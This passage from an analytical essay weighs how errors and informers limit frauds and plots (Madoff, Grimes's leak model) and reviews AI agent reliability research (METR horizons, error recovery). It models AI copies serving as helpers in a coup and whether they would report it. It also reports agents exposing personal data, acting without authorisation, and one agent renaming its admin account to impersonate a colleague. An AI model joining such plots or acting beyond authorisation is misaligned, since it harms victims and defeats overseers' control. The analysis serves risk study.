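Kotz found no sign that personal connections had influenced the staff. He blamed inexperience, poor planning and a focus on the wrong offences. Both of the later examinations looked mainly for front-running, or trading ahead of a client's order. Two offices ran them at the same time, and neither knew about the other's examination until Madoff mentioned it. Staff repeatedly caught him in contradictions and then accepted his explanations. At a hearing recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities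 and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010), Senator Richard Shelby complained that they had shown more deference to Madoff than to the people who reported him.

When Madoff testified in May 2006, he gave the investigators his account number at the depository. He later said he had thought it was "game over" and was "astonished" when nobody followed up (Insurance Journal, 2009). The failed inquiries even helped him, because he told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined his business.

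The financial crisis finally ended Madoff's fraud. In late 2008 clients asked for about $7 billion back, and he didn't have it. He confessed to his sons that December, they reported him, and the FBI arrested him the next day.

Madoff's long success did not depend on careful work. If each of the SEC's five inquiries had had an independent 50% chance of exposing him, he would have had only about a 3% chance of surviving all five. But the staff in all five relied on Madoff to explain the evidence against him, so the inquiries were not independent. He is famous partly because he lasted so long, so few fraudsters can expect the same luck. His case shows that noticing a fraud is not enough to expose it. In terms of the exposure formula, the risk stayed low because nobody who understood the evidence had the power to stop him.

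### How long a group can keep a secret

Madoff needed only a small circle of helpers. David Robert Grimes, a scientist then at Oxford, wanted to know how long a much larger group could keep quiet, mainly to test conspiracy theories such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumed that each of N people has a small chance p of leaking the secret in a given year, independently of the others. The expected number of leaks per year is then roughly

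φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N,

and the chance that the secret is out after t years is

L = 1 − e^(−φt).

He estimated p from three scandals: the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance, flawed forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. He assumed that each had reached a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out. That gave a leak rate of about four in a million per person per year for the surveillance and the Tuskegee study, and about 245 in a million for the forensic work.

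Grimes's own figures cast doubt on his conclusion that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable. At his lowest leak rate, 1,000 people have an even chance of keeping a secret for about 170 years, compared with about three years at his highest.

Critics attacked both the mathematics and the data. In a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, nmrqip (2016) noticed that some of the curves showed the chance of exposure falling over time, even though an exposed secret cannot become unknown again. Grimes had put a changing leak rate into a formula that works only for a constant one. In a *Correction* (2016), he fixed the equations and pointed out that the mistake did not affect his conclusions, which concerned groups of constant size.

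The complaint about the data is more serious. Another commenter in the same discussion argued that three leak rates, one of them more than 50 times the others, cannot support a general figure. The paper's editor replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, rejects Grimes's argument altogether and sees good reason to believe that some kinds of conspiracy do not tend to fail.

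Like the survey of fraudsters, Grimes's sample leaves out conspiracies that stayed secret, which makes leaks look more common than they are. On the other hand, he counted all 30,000 employees of the security agency as conspirators. If only 300 of them knew about the programme, the leak rate per person was 100 times his estimate.

The model also assumes that a single leak is enough to end a conspiracy. But people had questioned the ethics of the Tuskegee study for years before it became a scandal, and the FBI whistle-blower Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors before his case did. Like the complaints about Madoff, those warnings reached people who didn't act on them. The model also leaves out discovery by outsiders, such as police informers, which is a large part of the danger for coup plotters.

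### Colleagues who correct and colleagues who report

Helpers can repair a plotter's mistakes, but they can also refuse to take part, argue against the plan or go to the police. This risk is especially serious for coup plotters. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) argues that coups succeed when the plotters convince other officers that the coup is bound to succeed, which means they have to win over people who could stop them.

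A simple calculation can weigh the benefit of helpers, who catch errors, against the risk that they report the plot. Suppose a plotter working alone has a 0.1% chance of making an uncorrected error at each of 1,000 steps, and any such error is fatal to the plot. Each helper finds half of the errors that the others have missed and has a 20% chance of reporting the plot.

| Helpers | No fatal error | Nobody reports | Plot succeeds |
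|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 100% | 37% |
| 1 | 61% | 80% | 49% |
| 2 | 78% | 64% | 50% |
| 3 | 88% | 51% | 45% |
| 5 | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 11% | 11% |

The first helper makes the plot more likely to succeed, but each extra helper finds fewer new errors and is just as likely to report it. A plotter with ten helpers is less likely to succeed than one working alone. If each helper had only a 2% chance of reporting the plot, the best number of helpers would be five, and the plot would succeed about 88% of the time.

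The data on fraud don't directly measure the chance that one colleague will report another, but the Andersen study suggests a rough ceiling. If a typical corporate fraud had three helpers and only a third of frauds came to light by any route, each helper had at most about a 13% chance of exposing it. At that rate, a plotter would do best with two or three helpers. Paying helpers can lower the risk further. According to Dyck and colleagues, Madoff paid employees such as Frank DiPascali lavishly to keep quiet.

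In small groups of loyal or well-paid people, the benefit of members repairing each other's errors probably outweighs the risk that one of them will expose the scheme. The risk of exposure probably outweighs that benefit in large groups, unless the organisation can suppress leaks, as the Soviet state did. These figures still understate how much colleagues restrain wrongdoing, because they leave out frauds that never began. An accountant who refuses to sign something may stop a fraud without anyone recording it.

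Using copies of one AI system as helpers could change both the chance that someone reports a plot and the chance that errors are corrected. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of reporting the plot, and all its copies make the same choice. With ten copies, the chance that nobody reports is 80%, compared with 11% for ten people who each have the same 20% chance but decide independently. If the copies also corrected errors as well as the people in the table, the plot would succeed about 80% of the time. But if they all missed the same errors and so corrected nothing, it would succeed only about 29% of the time, less often than a plotter working alone.

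The correlation can also improve safety. If a model reliably refused to take part, every copy would refuse, whereas a plotter turned down by one person can look for someone less scrupulous. However, copies given different instructions may behave differently, and in one real attack some AI agents joined in while others stayed out. If copies decided independently, a plot involving many of them would be as hard to keep secret as one involving many people.

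Copies that work together may also leave written messages, which human plotters can avoid by talking in private. An operator who reads those messages could expose a plot even if no copy reported it. But the operator would have to check the copies' account of their actions against an independent record, which the SEC's staff failed to do with Madoff.

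## How success falls with task length for AI agents and for people

Unlike a coup, a test task can be repeated, so it is possible to measure how often an AI agent succeeds at it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, does this with tasks of very different lengths and pays human experts to attempt most of them too. Its data allow a direct comparison of how quickly agents and people start to fail as tasks get longer, though the data on people are weaker.

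### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method. METR first measures how long each task takes a person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as quickly as possible. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average.

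An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's chance of success against the logarithm of task length. The agent's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

"Length" here means the length of one connected piece of work. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 workers could each do one. By the same logic, sending 100,000 phishing emails is a short task, while breaking into a network where each step depends on what the last one revealed is a long one. A short time horizon therefore limits the complexity of an agent's projects but not the amount of damage they can do.

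In the original paper, the best models, such as OpenAI's o3, had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The tasks soon became too easy for later models. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger set as nearly saturated.

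That month METR gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour. In March it corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the 50% figure to about 12 hours. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. When an agent passes nearly every task, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to half.

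Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) took on this problem in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer, and others that are more open-ended. The models kept improving quickly on tasks where a program can check the answer, but did worse on tasks that need judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its researchers found none of them useful.

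### A half-life for agents

If an agent can do a day's work, it isn't obvious why it can't do two days' work by doing one day's work twice. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple answer. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. An agent that completes Monday's work half the time will complete both Monday's and Tuesday's a quarter of the time. If T is the 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

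0.5^(t/T).

T is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. This is LeCun's formula for compounding errors, with task length measured in minutes instead of steps, so it has the same implications for very long tasks.

It also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to succeed more reliably. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord checked the 80% figure against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, or about a quarter as long. He considered that close enough to a third given the noise. The prediction fits Claude Opus 4.6 much worse, since its 80% horizon in February was about a fourteenth of its 50% horizon.

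Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them means failing the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. He presented this as a hypothesis about METR's tasks that might not apply to other tasks.

He also noticed that people did not fit the pattern. Human experts succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, they would have succeeded about 6% of the time on 12-hour tasks, but the actual rate was above 20%.

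### A hazard rate that falls

Gus Hamilton tested the idea in a blog post in January 2026. He started from a puzzle about cancer: a blue whale has about 1,000 times as many cells as a person, so it should get cancer far more often, but it doesn't. The probable explanation is that large animals evolved better ways to correct errors in their cells. Hamilton (2026) asked whether agents that take on longer tasks show anything similar, and fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers and doctors use for failures whose rate changes over time. In terms of the 50% horizon, the chance of success is

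0.5^((t/T)^k).

When k is 1, this is Ord's half-life model. The hazard rate falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model and for people. It was mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for recent models and about 0.37 for people. Each time the elapsed length of the task doubles, the hazard rate falls by about a quarter if k is 0.6 and by about a third if k is 0.37.

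Small differences in k have large effects far from the 50% point. The table compares workers who all have a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| k | 6-minute task | 1-hour task | 10-hour task | 100-hour task | 1,000-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 (people) | 88% | 74% | 50% | 20% | 2% |
| 0.6 (many models) | 96% | 84% | 50% | 6% | 0.002% |
| 0.9 (some models) | 99% | 92% | 50% | 0.4% | Practically 0 |
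| 1 (constant hazard rate) | 99% | 93% | 50% | 0.1% | Practically 0 |

People do worse than agents on short tasks and better on very long ones. Of 100 people, 26 would fail the one-hour task, compared with 16 of 100 agents with a k of 0.6. But 20 of the people would complete the 100-hour task, compared with six of the agents. This is because people have a lower k, which means that many of their attempts fail near the start and the rest seldom fail later.

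Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published on 4 February 2026. He was persuaded because every model had a k significantly below 1. A better fit alone would not have been enough, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He pointed out that k had stayed around 0.6 as models improved over the years, so the shape of the decline had hardly changed. Horizons had grown because newer models had a lower hazard rate throughout the task.

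Claude Opus 4.5 had a very long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon, which is what a low, human-like k would produce. Ord was quite sure that Hamilton would find a low k for it. Instead, Hamilton found that its k was similar to other models' and its overall hazard level was similar to people's. This puzzled Ord, who suspected that the data for any single model were too noisy to explain the result.

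The right-hand side of the table matters most to sceptics about catastrophe. A project that would take a skilled person a working year, about 2,000 hours, is 125 times as long as a 16-hour horizon. On a project of that length, an agent with a k of 0.6 would almost never succeed, even with thousands of attempts, while a person with the same horizon would succeed about once or twice in 100 attempts. If this difference is real, judging agents by the human record of conquests and frauds overstates the danger they pose, at least on long projects they carry out alone.

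The protection may not last, because seven doublings would lengthen a 16-hour horizon to a working year. That would take about four years at the pace in Kwa and colleagues' paper, or a little over two years at the four-month doubling time that Newsroom America reports for METR's earlier chart.

### How much the curves can bear

Hamilton is cautious about his result. METR's S-shaped curve and the Weibull curve fit the data about equally well. Each fit better for seven models, and METR's fit slightly better in a combined analysis. The two curves nearly coincide for success rates between 20% and 80%, where most of the useful data lie, but separate quickly outside that range.

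The data don't show whether METR's type of curve or the Weibull curve is right, and the two differ widely for long tasks. If both are equally steep at the 50% point and the Weibull curve has a k of 0.6, METR's curve gives a 13% chance of success at ten times the horizon, while the Weibull curve gives 6%. At 100 times the horizon, the chances are about 2% and 0.002%. For a task of that length, an attacker who could make repeated, independent attempts would need about 33 for an even chance of success under METR's curve, and about 41,000 under the Weibull curve.

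The same uncertainty affects estimates for very reliable work. Ord reports that the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's. He slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before looking at the data, but he calls the 99% horizon deeply uncertain. Hamilton estimates that measuring failure rates as low as 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, whereas METR has 228.

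With a k of 0.37 and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, the human curve also implies that people reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take less than a tenth of a second. Tested pilots and typists do far better. Either the curve is wrong for short tasks, or the experts failed some of METR's short tasks for reasons that have little to do with ordinary human reliability, such as unclear instructions or impatience.

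The fall in the hazard rate was also not directly observed, because the curves show whether attempts at tasks of different lengths succeeded, not when each failed attempt went wrong. Hamilton infers that a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later. That may be true, but the curve could have the same shape even if nobody became steadier during a task.

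In 2025, Ord raised the possibility that the human hazard rate only appears to fall because METR puts all the human experts on one curve, while it draws a separate curve for each model. Mixing people of different ability makes the group's hazard rate fall over time even if each person's is constant. If half the experts had a half-life of 25 minutes and the other half had a half-life of ten hours, the second group would soon make up nearly all the experts who had not yet failed. Together, the two groups would succeed on 49% of 90-minute tasks and 22% of 12-hour tasks, almost exactly the human pattern that Ord noticed.

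A 24-fold difference between trained professionals is hard to believe, so differences in ability probably don't explain the whole gap. But some experts must also have known more than others about a particular task, which adds to the variation between them. Differences between tasks have a similar effect on the agents' curves, because an agent that faces some easy tasks and some impossible ones will appear to have a falling hazard rate even if it never recovers from a mistake.

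### Who attempted the human tasks

METR measures a task's length by how long people took when they succeeded, which can distort a plot of the same people's success rates against task length. If a task defeats most people but a few experts finish it quickly, it is recorded as a short task with a high human failure rate. This alone would make people look bad at short tasks. METR also estimates the length of some tasks because it has no reliable human times for them.

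In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated how much these choices affect the agents' results. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, even the doubling time could be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger experts, a bias ErnestScribbler did not test for.

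The trend in agents' horizons is fairly well established, but their exact level is less certain, and the human curve is the least certain of the three. METR collected the human attempts mainly to measure the tasks. An experiment on human endurance would instead give the same people many tasks of every length, pay them enough to keep going, and record when and why each attempt failed.

The experts had also never seen the projects before, and METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer. Most people who finish a year-long project have colleagues, notes and months of familiarity with it, so METR's tasks may understate how well people do on long work, particularly inside an organisation.

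### Long tasks and hard tasks

Longer tasks are usually harder, so a drop in success on eight-hour tasks may be due to their length or their difficulty. Hamilton therefore writes of "task time/difficulty" as a single quantity. Some long tasks are not hard, however, such as waiting outside a house all night before burgling it.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, William Fithian (2026) examined how length relates to difficulty in METR's 228 tasks, using results from 26 AI systems. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the systems. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of length. Raising a system's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Any formula that treats each minute alike will misjudge tasks that take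 between about two and 30 minutes.

The results for long tasks are uneven too. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* noticed that Claude models did better on tasks of eight to 16 hours than on tasks of two to four hours, while GPT models mostly did worse as tasks got longer, as expected. The commenter suspected that, after heavy training on problems with checkable answers, task length no longer predicted difficulty. There were only 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, so a few that happened to suit Claude could also explain the result.

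A test called LOCA-Bench comes closer to separating the two, because it increases the amount of material an agent has to work through. Arachne Mag's *AI's Reliability Gap* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 96% of the time with 8,000 tokens of material but only 14.7% of the time with 256,000. If each additional token had carried the same risk, the second figure would have been about 27%. The agent's hazard rate therefore seems to have risen with length, the opposite of Hamilton's finding. Tokens of material aren't hours of work, but the result shows that agents' hazard rates don't always fall with length.

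OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026, agents completed without help 46% of its own researchers' tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The March figures were 23% and 13%. Under a constant hazard rate, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so 46% would have fallen to about 21%. The decline was smaller than a constant hazard rate predicts in both months, corresponding to a k of about 0.45, which is nearer to Hamilton's value for people than to his value for most models.

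Two points give only a very rough curve, and the mixture of tasks again affects the result. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run its models for users. Watching a training run can take hours without being difficult. If the longer category contains many such tasks, the agents will appear to handle long tasks well.

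The level of agents' success is easier to interpret than the shape of its decline with task length. Agents inside OpenAI failed more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks in the same year that METR measured a horizon of at least 16 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues from OpenAI and Google data that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overestimate what agents can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, because they come with clear instructions and an automatic score and seldom involve other people. Most harmful projects have none of these advantages and also face resistance from their victims.

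### The same agent on the same task

A 50% success rate can mean that an agent has an even chance on every task, or that it always completes half and always fails the rest. Results on METR's tasks are a mix of the two. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and got mixed results on the rest. Trying again would have helped only with the mixed third.

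Researchers report both how often an agent succeeds at least once in several attempts and how often it succeeds in all of them. Someone who uses an agent to run a bank needs it to succeed every time, but a thief may need it to succeed only once. If an agent succeeds in 80% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts and a 41% chance of succeeding in all four.

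Two tests that Arachne Mag describes show how much the pattern varies. On real tax questions, GPT-5.5 Pro succeeded about 78% of the time on a single attempt and got about 29% of questions right five times out of five, which is what independent errors would produce. In a simulated bank's customer service department, GPT-5.5 succeeded about 37% of the time on a single attempt and completed about 21% of the tasks four times out of four. Independent errors would have reduced that to 2%, so the model evidently handled some requests reliably and consistently failed many others. After a failure, another attempt is therefore much more likely to help on the tax questions than in the bank, where it would be better to try a different task.

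Rabanser and colleagues turn this into a measure of consistency. If p is the share of runs in which an agent completes a task, its score for that task is (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds 80% of the time, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The measure also covers how much the agent's actions, time and cost vary from run to run. They name consistency and agents' ability to predict their own failures as the two areas that most need research.

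An agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent, so a high consistency score does not always mean that an agent is useful. An inconsistent agent may still be dangerous, because an attacker may be able to discard the failures and try again. Rabanser and colleagues also note that agents taking a different route on each run are harder to audit. Investigators who have learned to recognise one attack may not recognise the next one by the same agent.

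### Steady errors and scattered errors

Consistency also matters to the debate about whether AI systems might pursue goals of their own. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models fail by steadily doing the wrong thing or by doing different wrong things each time. They borrowed a standard division from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

If the right answer to a question is A, a model that answers B every time has only bias, while one that scatters its answers among A, B, C and D also has variance. Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error, so it ranges from 0, when every error is consistent, to 1, when none is.

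The researchers usually took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tests included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about an AI system's attitude to risky behaviour. On all of these tests, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Models also reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the link between longer reasoning and incoherence. The researchers therefore compared answers to the same question that used more reasoning than usual with those that used less. The longer ones were noticeably more incoherent, though about as accurate on average. This rules out differences between questions as the explanation, but a model may still reason for longer when it is already confused.

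Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were just as scattered or more so, although this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to persistently pursue a wrong goal. They think this makes it more important to study how training can reward the wrong thing.

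Error-incoherence is the share of a model's total error that is not steady, so it can rise while steady errors remain just as common. If total error rises from 25 to 40 and the steady part stays at 20, incoherence rises from 20% to 50%. When steady errors do become rarer, the benchmark shows that the model is better at finding correct answers, but this is little evidence of what it would do with a goal that conflicted with its instructions. For the open-ended questions about risky behaviour, the researchers could not define bias, the steady part of error, and measured only how much the answers varied.

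Errors that vary randomly between attempts are also the easiest to remove. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several answers reduced incoherence, as voting theory predicts for independent errors. An attacker who can sample repeatedly before acting could therefore filter out many of these errors.

Accidents don't require such persistence or a long time horizon. According to Arachne Mag's summary of tests by Rabanser and colleagues, GPT-5.5 committed medium- or high-severity safety violations on 6% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 on 12%. These included exposing personal data and acting without authorisation. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

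## Whether AI agents notice and repair their own mistakes

A test score records whether an agent finished a task, but not whether it went wrong on the way and recovered. Finding that out requires reading the runs step by step, as Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) did for 2,518 runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. Agents used a computer by typing commands in 1,851 of the runs, repaired real software in 565, and analysed biological data in 102. The software runs averaged 28 steps and the computer-use runs 33, and the longest had 200. Most of the agents used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

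Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled their disagreements. They counted a step as a mistake only if it changed something, was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and led away from a solution. Reading the wrong file, for example, did not count because it changed nothing.

### After the first mistake

The readers found a first mistake in about 1,120 runs. The agent still completed the task in 30.5% of these runs, and in 38.5% it never acknowledged the mistake. When it did notice, it was usually because of an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught the mistake only about one time in seven. Failures were also hard for an observer to spot, because about 84% of failed software and computer-use runs ended on a step that looked correct.

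In 46% of the runs that went wrong, the agent's first mistake was in reasoning or planning. Invalid commands and repeated actions were more common overall, but they mostly resulted from a mistake several steps earlier. People have a similar weakness. They notice most of their typing errors but almost none of the errors in their overall plans.

Rahman and colleagues call their results on recovery and detection directional. They used language models to judge from an agent's written reasoning whether it had noticed its mistake, and the models may have misread some of that reasoning. The recovery rate also excludes the 588 failed runs that had no single decisive mistake, about 43% of all failures.

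### Feedback from the environment

Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still completed 72% of those tasks. Computer-use agents usually noticed their first mistake but completed only 19% of the tasks.

The researchers attribute the contrast to feedback. When an agent breaks a program, a failing test reveals the mistake even if the agent didn't suspect one, and a passing test later confirms the repair. Computer-use tasks seldom offer that kind of check, so an agent may know that it is in trouble without knowing how to recover. Noticing a mistake made almost no difference by itself, since within each kind of work, the recovery rates of agents that noticed and agents that didn't differed by at most two percentage points.

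The audit's counts imply that software runs without any marked mistake succeeded about three quarters of the time, only slightly more often than runs with one. In computer use, runs without a marked mistake succeeded about half the time, compared with 19% for the rest. Half of these apparently faultless runs still failed, which shows that the readers' marks leave out a lot.

The overall recovery rate of 30.5% therefore averages two very different figures. It is close to the lower one because nearly three quarters of the runs came from computer use, and a sample with more software work would have produced a much higher rate. The rate depends on the environment as well as the agent. The pattern appeared with all four harnesses (the programs that connect a model to its tools) that the researchers compared.

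Harmful projects probably also differ in how much feedback they provide. Someone who tries to break into a computer soon learns whether an attempt worked, but someone who deceives a person may get no feedback, because a victim who becomes suspicious has good reason to hide it.

Even the software agents were far too unreliable for a long project in which they had to recover from mistakes without help. The counts imply roughly one unrecovered first mistake per 240 steps in software and one per 86 steps in computer use. To have an even chance of completing a 1,000-step project, an agent could make only about one per 1,400 steps. The measured rates understate the problem because they leave out failures without a clear first mistake and include steps that agents took after a run was already lost. Newer models presumably do better, but they would have to improve on these rates at least sixfold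 in software and 16-fold in computer use.

### How agents compare with people

Agents fail to notice 38.5% of their first mistakes. Airline crews miss or ignore about 45% of their errors, and people overlook roughly half of the wrong formulas in spreadsheets. These figures measure different things, so the lower one for agents doesn't show that they catch mistakes better than people do.

The cockpit observers counted even trivial departures from procedure, while the readers of the agents' runs counted only mistakes that led away from a solution. A crew that lets half of its trivial errors pass may still catch nearly all the serious ones, but the cockpit figure can't show whether it does. In the agents' figure, a mistake also counts as noticed if the agent noticed it after the computer displayed an error message.

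The comparison is also uneven because pilots are trained professionals who repeat a familiar job in a cockpit designed around human error, whereas the agents were general systems facing a new problem each time. A fair test would give people and agents the same tasks and have the same observers mark both by the same rules.

Agents and people are easier to compare on how often they make mistakes. Rahman and colleagues have labels for every step of the software and computer-use runs, which mark 4.3% of the software steps and 10.9% of the computer-use steps as wrong. The first figure falls within Panko's range of 1% to 5% for simple mental work, but the match is loose because one agent step may be a single command or a whole script.

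Successful runs also contain mistakes. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs by five models for *AgentProcessBench*. In successful runs, between 3.8% and 14% of the steps were wrong, depending on the kind of task. In one set of long conversations with simulated users, there was about one wrong step per successful run. The labelers also marked steps as wrong when they depended on an earlier mistake, so the number of new mistakes was lower. Agents, like people, can clearly finish a task of a dozen steps with an error rate of several percent per step.

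### One mistake after another

Agents' mistakes come in clusters. In the audit, a step that followed a correct one was wrong 3.0% of the time in software and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, the rates were 40.4% and 58.1%, about 11 to 14 times as high.

This partly tests Miranda's model, in which an agent leaves the track and can return to it later. After a wrong step, the software agents took a correct one about 60% of the time, well above the 20% chance of returning in the earlier example. But an agent can take a correct step while still off track. After deleting the wrong file, for example, it can still list the remaining ones correctly. This is probably why so many failed runs ended on a step that looked fine.

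Mistakes can cluster because one causes the next or because every part of the task is hard. Separating these explanations requires changing the number of earlier mistakes while keeping the task the same, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*.

In one study, each model received a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn the model was given a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning and the model had all the facts, so it could fail only in carrying out the steps. Nearly all the models did a single addition almost perfectly. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

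The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation record with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones and measured its accuracy on turn 100. The more wrong answers the record contained, the worse the model did, even though the record's length stayed the same. Larger models coped better with long records, but their own past errors still lowered their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues suggest this happens because much of a language model's training consists of predicting how a text continues, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another one. People, by contrast, usually get better at a repetitive task with practice.

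By contrast, the versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering stayed just as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their written reasoning never referred back to those answers, which may be why the errors did no harm. Reasoning also let models do far more additions in one go. GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432.

Other remedies had mixed results. Telling models to check their previous total before each addition helped the Gemma3 models at first, but they then ran out of room for text. It hardly helped the Qwen3 reasoning models, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Deleting the older turns worked well, but only because the latest total contained everything the model needed, whereas an agent halfway through a real project usually needs its earlier history.

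Reasoning models are therefore free of one cause of repeated errors, at least in this test. But the audit included GPT-5, a reasoning model, and mistakes still clustered across its sample. In a real task, a wrong step changes the world as well as the record, and a deleted file stays deleted even if the agent reasons well afterwards. Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failures from three more realistic agent tests. They estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled the effect they had found, though they warn that such judgements are subjective.

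### Agents as their own checkers

Agents seem to find other people's mistakes more easily than their own. In *Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a test called ReflecTool-Bench from 968 conversations in which an assistant uses software tools for a user, and planted mistakes by both the user and the assistant. The 12 models they tested reliably identified the user's errors but struggled with the assistant's. The models' performance dropped sharply when they went from criticising someone else's conversation to finding and repairing their own mistakes. Some of that drop may be because repair is harder than criticism.

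Self-checking is even harder in open-ended work. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight leading models to write valid questions for a science test, criticise their own work and revise it. The models averaged about one valid question on the first try, and revision helped only modestly. Models marketed for reasoning did no better than the others. Earlier studies had often used problems with a clear right answer, which can make self-correction look more effective than it is. The result fits the audit, where agents recovered best when a test could reveal their mistakes.

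Avoiding mistakes and repairing them may be separate skills. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and used a larger model to judge its runs. The small model got 19.5% of its steps wrong and later repaired 18.7% of those errors. Conventional training, which rewards a model for completing tasks, reduced the number of errors but hardly changed the share it repaired. A method that rewarded recovery raised that share by about 2.5 percentage points more than conventional training did. Results from one small model aren't conclusive, but they are consistent with Ord's observation that agents' horizons have grown without much change in the shape of their curves. Agents could continue to handle longer tasks without getting much better at recovering when a task goes wrong.

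Sometimes an agent misses its own mistake even when it has seen the evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent logged into the company chat as an administrator and changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague, addressed it to Alex, and waited. For 81 more turns, until the run ended, it reported that it was still waiting. Two screens had shown the agent what was wrong, but it never checked whom it had asked.

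### Copies as colleagues

If models judge others' work better than their own, a second agent might notice what the first one misses, as a co-pilot does. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents with different roles. The fault typically arose about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the failure. In 88% of those cases no agent acted on it, much as the SEC's staff did nothing with the evidence they had against Madoff. In 31% of all the runs a problem was flagged, but no response removed the fault.

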